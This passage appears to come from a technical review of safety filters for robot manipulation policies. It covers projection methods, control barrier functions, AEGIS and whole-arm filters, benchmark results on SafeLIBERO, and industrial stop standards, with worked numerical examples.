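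Speed violations also predicted task failure poorly, scoring between 0.41 and 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Frequent reversals of direction scored between 0.79 and 0.93. Gupta describes SafeContract as monitoring infrastructure, not a safety guarantee.

### Projection onto the permitted set

Clipping is a special case of projection, which replaces the model's action a with the nearest permitted one:

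minimise ‖a′ − a‖² subject to a′ ∈ A_safe(s).

For an action chunk, the filter also has to predict where each command takes the robot. It then searches for the nearest series of states and actions that satisfies

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), with every sₜ and aₜ permitted,

where f is now a model of the robot's motion.

*Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (DPCC; Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig, 2024) applies this projection after each of a diffusion model's 20 denoising steps. It also allows for errors in f. If the real state can differ from the predicted one by at most γ after a time step, DPCC shrinks the permitted region by γ on every side. With γ = 0.01 rad, the upper limit used for joint 1 would drop from 2.8973 to 2.8873 rad.

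The DPCC paper tests the method on a simulated arm that moves its gripper in a plane past six obstacles and around forbidden regions that were not part of the training task. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation.

| Method | Without the margin γ | With the margin γ |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model alone | 7% | not tested |
| Projection without a motion model | 7% | 7% |
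| One projection after sampling | 32% | 96% |
| DPCC, projection at every step | 49% | 98% |

The margin mattered more than the timing of the projection. Projecting at every step mainly helped the robot reach the goal faster, in an average of 69 steps instead of 79.

Römer and colleagues prove that DPCC never breaks a constraint if the error stays below a bound γ and every projection has a solution. In the experiment, they estimated γ from 100 runs, so a later error could exceed it. The obstacles also make the permitted set non-convex, so a numerical solver can fail to find a solution even when one exists. The state consists of gripper positions, so the proof does not cover the rest of the arm.

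A path can avoid every obstacle and still require more than the motors can deliver. Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *DDAT*, therefore project each predicted state onto the reachable set of the previous one,

R(sₜ) = { f(sₜ, a) : a is a permitted command }.

The method runs the most extreme commands through a simulator, approximates R as the region between the resulting states, and moves the predicted state to the nearest point in that region. The next step starts from that point. A seven-joint arm has 2⁷ = 128 extreme combinations of commands, so a 16-step chunk would take 2,048 simulator steps. The experiments used walking robots and a quadcopter.

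The approximation assumes that the reachable set is convex, an assumption that fails when the robot makes or breaks contact. Moving each state to the nearest reachable point can also make the path diverge, as happened with a simulated hopping robot even though a feasible path lay close to the original prediction. A reachable state may still be in collision, so DDAT needs a separate constraint for clearance.

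### Does projection spoil the motion?

Demonstrators pass the post, which has a 5 cm radius, at 10 cm on either side. If the model outputs a path through the centre, the smallest correction that gives a permitted path moves the gripper 5 cm sideways, to the edge of the post. No demonstrator took that path, and it leaves no clearance.

Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, object to projection for this reason. They trained a diffusion model on points in a ring and then forbade part of the plane. When they projected at every denoising step, all 64 samples avoided the forbidden area, but 31 lay far outside the ring. An early projection acts on a sample that is still mostly noise and can commit it to the wrong region. Similarly, when Bouvier and colleagues projected from the first, noisiest denoising step, nearly 90% of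 the simulated hoppers had fallen after 150 steps, compared with about 20% when projection started later.

As an alternative, Jung and colleagues propose JM2D, which generates a plan together with a backup manoeuvre. At each denoising step, it completes many candidate pairs, checks which are compatible and steers the sample toward those. On the ring, 60 of 64 samples were permitted and close to the training data. In a simulated maze, a separate safety filter intervened in 24% of steps with JM2D, compared with 52% when the planner generated plans independently of the backup.

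Jung and colleagues also re-tested DPCC on the arm task. It succeeded safely in 66–87% of runs on three obstacle layouts and in none on a fourth, more cluttered one. JM2D achieved 77–84% on the first three and 75% on the fourth. The margin probably explains DPCC's failure in clutter, since widening every obstacle by γ closes any gap narrower than 2γ. But DPCC's results on the first three layouts are also well below the 98% originally reported. Jung and colleagues trained their own planner and stopped runs after 200 steps instead of 300, so the results are not directly comparable.

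JM2D cannot enforce a constraint by itself. In the ring test, four of the 64 samples failed, and Jung and colleagues pass such samples to a conventional optimiser.

### A control barrier function for one joint

Let h be the distance that a joint has left before its upper limit:

h(q) = q_max − q.

The joint is within the limit as long as h ≥ 0. A control barrier function restricts how fast h may shrink, in proportion to what is left:

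ḣ ≥ −α h.

Here ḣ = −q̇, so the condition becomes

q̇ ≤ α (q_max − q).

With joint 1 at 2.80 rad, 0.0973 rad from its limit, and α = 2 per second, the highest permitted speed towards the limit is 2 × 0.0973 ≈ 0.195 rad/s. The filter reduces a command of 1 rad/s towards the limit to 0.195 rad/s, but leaves a command of 1 rad/s away from it unchanged. If the joint always moves towards the limit at the highest permitted speed, the remaining distance halves every 0.35 s and never reaches zero.

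This is much stricter than the braking bound given earlier, which allows 1.71 rad/s at the same angle. A larger α permits faster motion, but the joint must be able to decelerate at α times its current speed. At joint 1's top speed of 2.175 rad/s, α = 2 requires 4.35 rad/s², and the joint's maximum deceleration of 15 rad/s² is enough for any α up to 6.9. Joint 2 can brake only half as hard, so its largest usable α is about 3.4.

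The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously. If it holds each command for 50 ms, every step removes a fraction 0.05α of the remaining distance, which is 10% for α = 2. If α is above 20, the rule would allow a single step to cross the limit.

### Several constraints at once

For a whole arm, the filter looks for the joint velocities u closest to the model's velocities u_model that satisfy every barrier condition:

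minimise ‖u − u_model‖²

subject to

- uⱼ ≤ α (q_max,ⱼ − qⱼ) and uⱼ ≥ −α (qⱼ − q_min,ⱼ) for every joint j
- ∇d(q)·u + ∂d/∂t ≥ −α (d(q) − d_min) for every obstacle.

This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in milliseconds. In the second condition, ∇d(q)·u is the change in clearance caused by the arm's motion, and ∂d/∂t is the change caused by the obstacle's motion. This filter changes the model's command as much as the conditions require, whereas PhysVLA blends in a 5% correction.

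Suppose the clearance is 3 cm, the collision margin is 2 cm and α is 2. The arm may approach a stationary obstacle at no more than 2 cm/s, while motion parallel to its surface is unrestricted. If the obstacle moves towards the arm at 12 cm/s, the arm has to retreat at 10 cm/s or more.

The conditions can also contradict each other. If only joint 1 can produce this retreat, through a 0.4 m lever arm, it has to turn at 0.25 rad/s, but at 2.80 rad its joint limit allows only 0.195 rad/s in that direction. No command satisfies both conditions, so the program is infeasible, and the developers have to decide in advance what the robot does in that case.

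### AEGIS and SafeLIBERO

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) applies a control barrier function to the VLA π0.5. Its filter, AEGIS, first uses a vision-language model to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector then finds that object in the camera images, and AEGIS uses depth measurements to represent it as a cloud of points. AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid around the points and represents the gripper by a second ellipsoid. The barrier function h is the distance between the two ellipsoids, and a quadratic program corrects each command in about 0.36 ms.

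SafeLIBERO, built to test it, places obstacles in 16 LIBERO tasks, either near the target or in the robot's path. It has 32 scenarios with 50 runs each. A run counts as a collision if the designated obstacle moves by more than about 1 mm, a stricter threshold than the 5 mm SafeVLA-Bench uses for bystander objects.

| Permitted motion | Measure | π0.5 | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | Collision avoided | 18.7% | 77.9% |
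| Translation only | Task success | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Translation and rotation | Collision avoided | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Translation and rotation | Task success | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Task success rose because the unfiltered robot often knocked over obstacles, which then hid or blocked the target. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, later ran the AEGIS code with a different vision-language model. AEGIS avoided collisions in 69.25% of runs, almost the same rate as in the original test.

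### Correcting the chunk during sampling

AEGIS corrects one command at a time, so it may respond only when the gripper is already close to the obstacle. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, correct the whole chunk while π0.5 generates it. After each of ten sampling steps, their method adds up the commands to predict the gripper's path. It then requires

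Bⱼ ≥ (1 − γ) Bⱼ₋₁ for each of the ten commands,

where Bⱼ is the predicted clearance after command j minus a 1 cm margin, and γ here is a decay rate of 0.9. At most 90% of the spare clearance may therefore disappear in one step. If the path breaks the condition, a solver finds the smallest correction, and the model continues sampling from the corrected chunk.

On SafeLIBERO, the method avoided collisions in 82.81% of runs and completed the task in 81.62%. English and colleagues compare these rates with 77.85% and 68.13% for AEGIS. On the long tasks, the success rates were 76.75% for the method and 43.75% for AEGIS.

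The comparison favours the new method, which received the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while the AEGIS figures are the same as those Hu and colleagues obtained with cameras. The new method's runs also appear to have had more time. Hu and colleagues stopped the shorter tasks after 300 steps, but on one of these tasks the new method's runs averaged 484 steps. The higher success rate may partly reflect the extra time, so the results do not establish how much the correction during sampling contributed.

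### Guarding more of the arm

AEGIS and the constrained flow-matching method protect only the gripper. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and adds one barrier condition for each. These are its collision rates on SafeLIBERO with stationary obstacles:

| Protected parts | Obstacle located by cameras | Exact obstacle geometry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.44% | not applicable |
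| Gripper | 31.31% | 21.94% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.19% | 14.44% |

For moving obstacles, the filter tracks the obstacle's image from frame to frame using optical flow and shifts its ellipsoid accordingly. The average collision rate across six test conditions, one with a stationary obstacle, fell from 65.62% to 27.27%. These rates include cases in which the obstacle moved without the robot touching it. Counting only recorded contacts gives rates of 53.85% and 13.17%. A real SO-101 arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without.

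*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covers the full arm and any object it holds. Its filter builds a map of occupied space from depth cameras and computes h by solving Poisson's equation, with h fixed at zero on every obstacle surface. Between two walls 20 cm apart, for example, one solution is h(x) = x(20 − x), where x is the distance in cm from one wall. This h is zero at both walls and largest in the middle. The filter applies a barrier condition to many sample points on the arm's surface. It also enlarges the obstacles by the spacing of these points to protect the surface between them.

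On SafeLIBERO, the filter raised collision avoidance from 23.1% for plain π0.5 to 91.2%, the highest rate among the filters Wilkinson and colleagues compared. When the robot grasps an object, the filter adds sample points around it. The object usually starts in contact with a table, so the guarantee does not yet apply to it.

ATACOM builds the constraints into the coordinates in which the policy acts. For a joint limit, it introduces a slack variable s = q_max − q and allows only motions that keep q + s = q_max. The rate at which s can change shrinks with s, so the same command moves the joint less as it nears its limit. The method needs a model of the arm and a formula for each constraint. Gupta cites a 2025 paper by Tölle and colleagues that applies ATACOM to robot foundation models.

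### The arm's own stops and the safety standards

The manufacturer's controller runs below all of these filters. On the Panda, it aborts a motion when a command breaks a motion limit. This check needs only the commands, the joint sensors and a table of limits, so it does not depend on cameras or the learned model. Many arms also estimate contact forces and stop when these exceed a threshold, which limits the damage from a collision but cannot prevent the first contact.

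A robot takes time and distance to stop. Industrial standards define three categories of stop: category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brakes the robot and then cuts the power, and category 2 brakes it and leaves the power on.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. A manufacturer's arm can therefore meet Part 1 while the installation around it is unsafe. The new edition incorporates the rules in ISO/TS 15066 for robots that work beside people. SafeVLA-Bench's 200 N threshold is based on that specification.

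One of those rules sets the distance at which a robot must begin to stop for an approaching person:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot stops. S_r and S_s are how far the robot moves while it reacts and while it brakes. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches in before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Suppose the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 100 ms and brakes at 2 m/s², while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. Then S_h + S_r + S_s = 56 + 5 + 6.25 ≈ 67 cm, before adding C and the Z terms.

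When Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics in March 2025, it said the companion model Gemini Robotics-ER could be connected to low-level safety-critical controllers specific to each robot. It gave collision avoidance and limits on contact force as examples of established safety measures. In such a design, enforcing the physical limits depends on the controller the robot's builder supplies, even if the learned model can reason about safety.

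### What each guarantee depends on

| Method | Constraint covered | Information needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and rate limits | Joint targets and step sizes | Joint limits, previous target | Targets stay in range, but the joint may overshoot |
| Conformal bounds | Range of demonstrated actions | Held-out demonstrations | A chosen share of similar demonstrations falls inside |
| DPCC | Forbidden regions for the gripper | Motion model and its largest error | No violation if the error bound holds and every projection succeeds |
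| DDAT | What the motors can achieve | Simulator | Motion is feasible if the reachable sets are convex |
| JM2D | Any constraint that software can test | Planner, constraint test, backup optimiser | None without the backup |
| Barrier on a joint | Position limit | Joint angle, accurate speed control | The joint never crosses its limit |
| AEGIS | Gripper and one obstacle | Depth images, correctly named obstacle | No gripper collision if both ellipsoids enclose the real objects |
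| Constrained flow matching | Gripper path over one chunk | Exact obstacle positions | The predicted path keeps its margin if the solver succeeds |
| Whole-arm barriers | Modelled parts of the arm | Obstacle map, arm geometry, obstacle motion | Modelled parts stay clear if the map is right and every program is feasible |
| ATACOM | Constraints written as formulas | Arm model, obstacle positions | Constraints hold if the model and positions are right |
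| Controller stop | Joint limits, sometimes contact force | Joint sensors | The arm stops, but may already have hit something |

### Why do filters with a proof still collide?

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the fitted ellipsoid encloses the whole obstacle. In tests, AEGIS had a collision in 22–31% of runs. Before fitting the ellipsoid, it removes the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the point cloud to discard stray measurements, but this can also remove real parts of the obstacle. The filter may also protect the wrong object. This happened in six of Agarwal and Raghunathan's 624 runs with one kind of moving obstacle, because the vision-language model chose a plausible but incorrect name.

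Agarwal and Raghunathan's results suggest that perception explains only part of the remaining collisions, although Hu and colleagues consider it the main cause. With the gripper-only filter, collisions occurred in 31.31% of runs when cameras located the obstacle and in 21.94% when the filter had exact obstacle geometry, a reduction of less than a third. Protecting the wrist and forearm as well lowered the rate to 14.44%, so unprotected links also account for some of the collisions.

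The remaining collisions could have several other causes. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter does not cover the elbow or upper arm. It uses the gripper's command to predict how each link will move, but the controller may use different joint velocities than the prediction assumes. When the program is infeasible, the filter passes the model's original command through. Some collisions may also be indirect, for example when the robot pushes another object into the obstacle. The experiments do not separate these causes.

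An estimate of an obstacle's position goes out of date when the obstacle moves. In one test, Agarwal and Raghunathan left the ellipsoid in place and moved the obstacle away from it. The filter kept 82% of its benefit when the obstacle moved 2.5 cm and 28% when it moved 5 cm. The obstacles in the moving tests cover 5 cm in one second. Updating the position more often than every 250 ms did not help, because the tracking error was already almost 5 cm. The filter's program also leaves out the ∂d/∂t term, so it does not make the arm retreat in advance from an approaching obstacle.

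A delayed joint reading weakens even the one-joint rule. Suppose the sensor reports 2.80 rad, but the reading is 100 ms old and the joint has been turning at 0.5 rad/s. The joint is now at 2.85 rad, where the rule permits 0.095 rad/s, but the filter uses the old reading and allows 0.195 rad/s. The calculations on sensor noise also apply to a filter, so its margin has to cover measurement error as well as the clearance the operator wants.

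A filter can also push the robot into states absent from the policy's training data. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the gripper higher than in most training examples, after which π0.5 behaved erratically and did not return to the task. On the long tasks with rotation, AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 16.5% to 59.8% but lowered task success from 54.3% to 46.3%. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of runs that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.94% when the filter protected the gripper, wrist and forearm.

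The difficulty is partly that the model plans a whole chunk without information about how the filter will change it. It gets a new image only when the chunk ends, and may then command the same blocked motion again. Agarwal and Raghunathan suggest feeding the corrections back to the policy and adding a safe fallback for infeasible programs.
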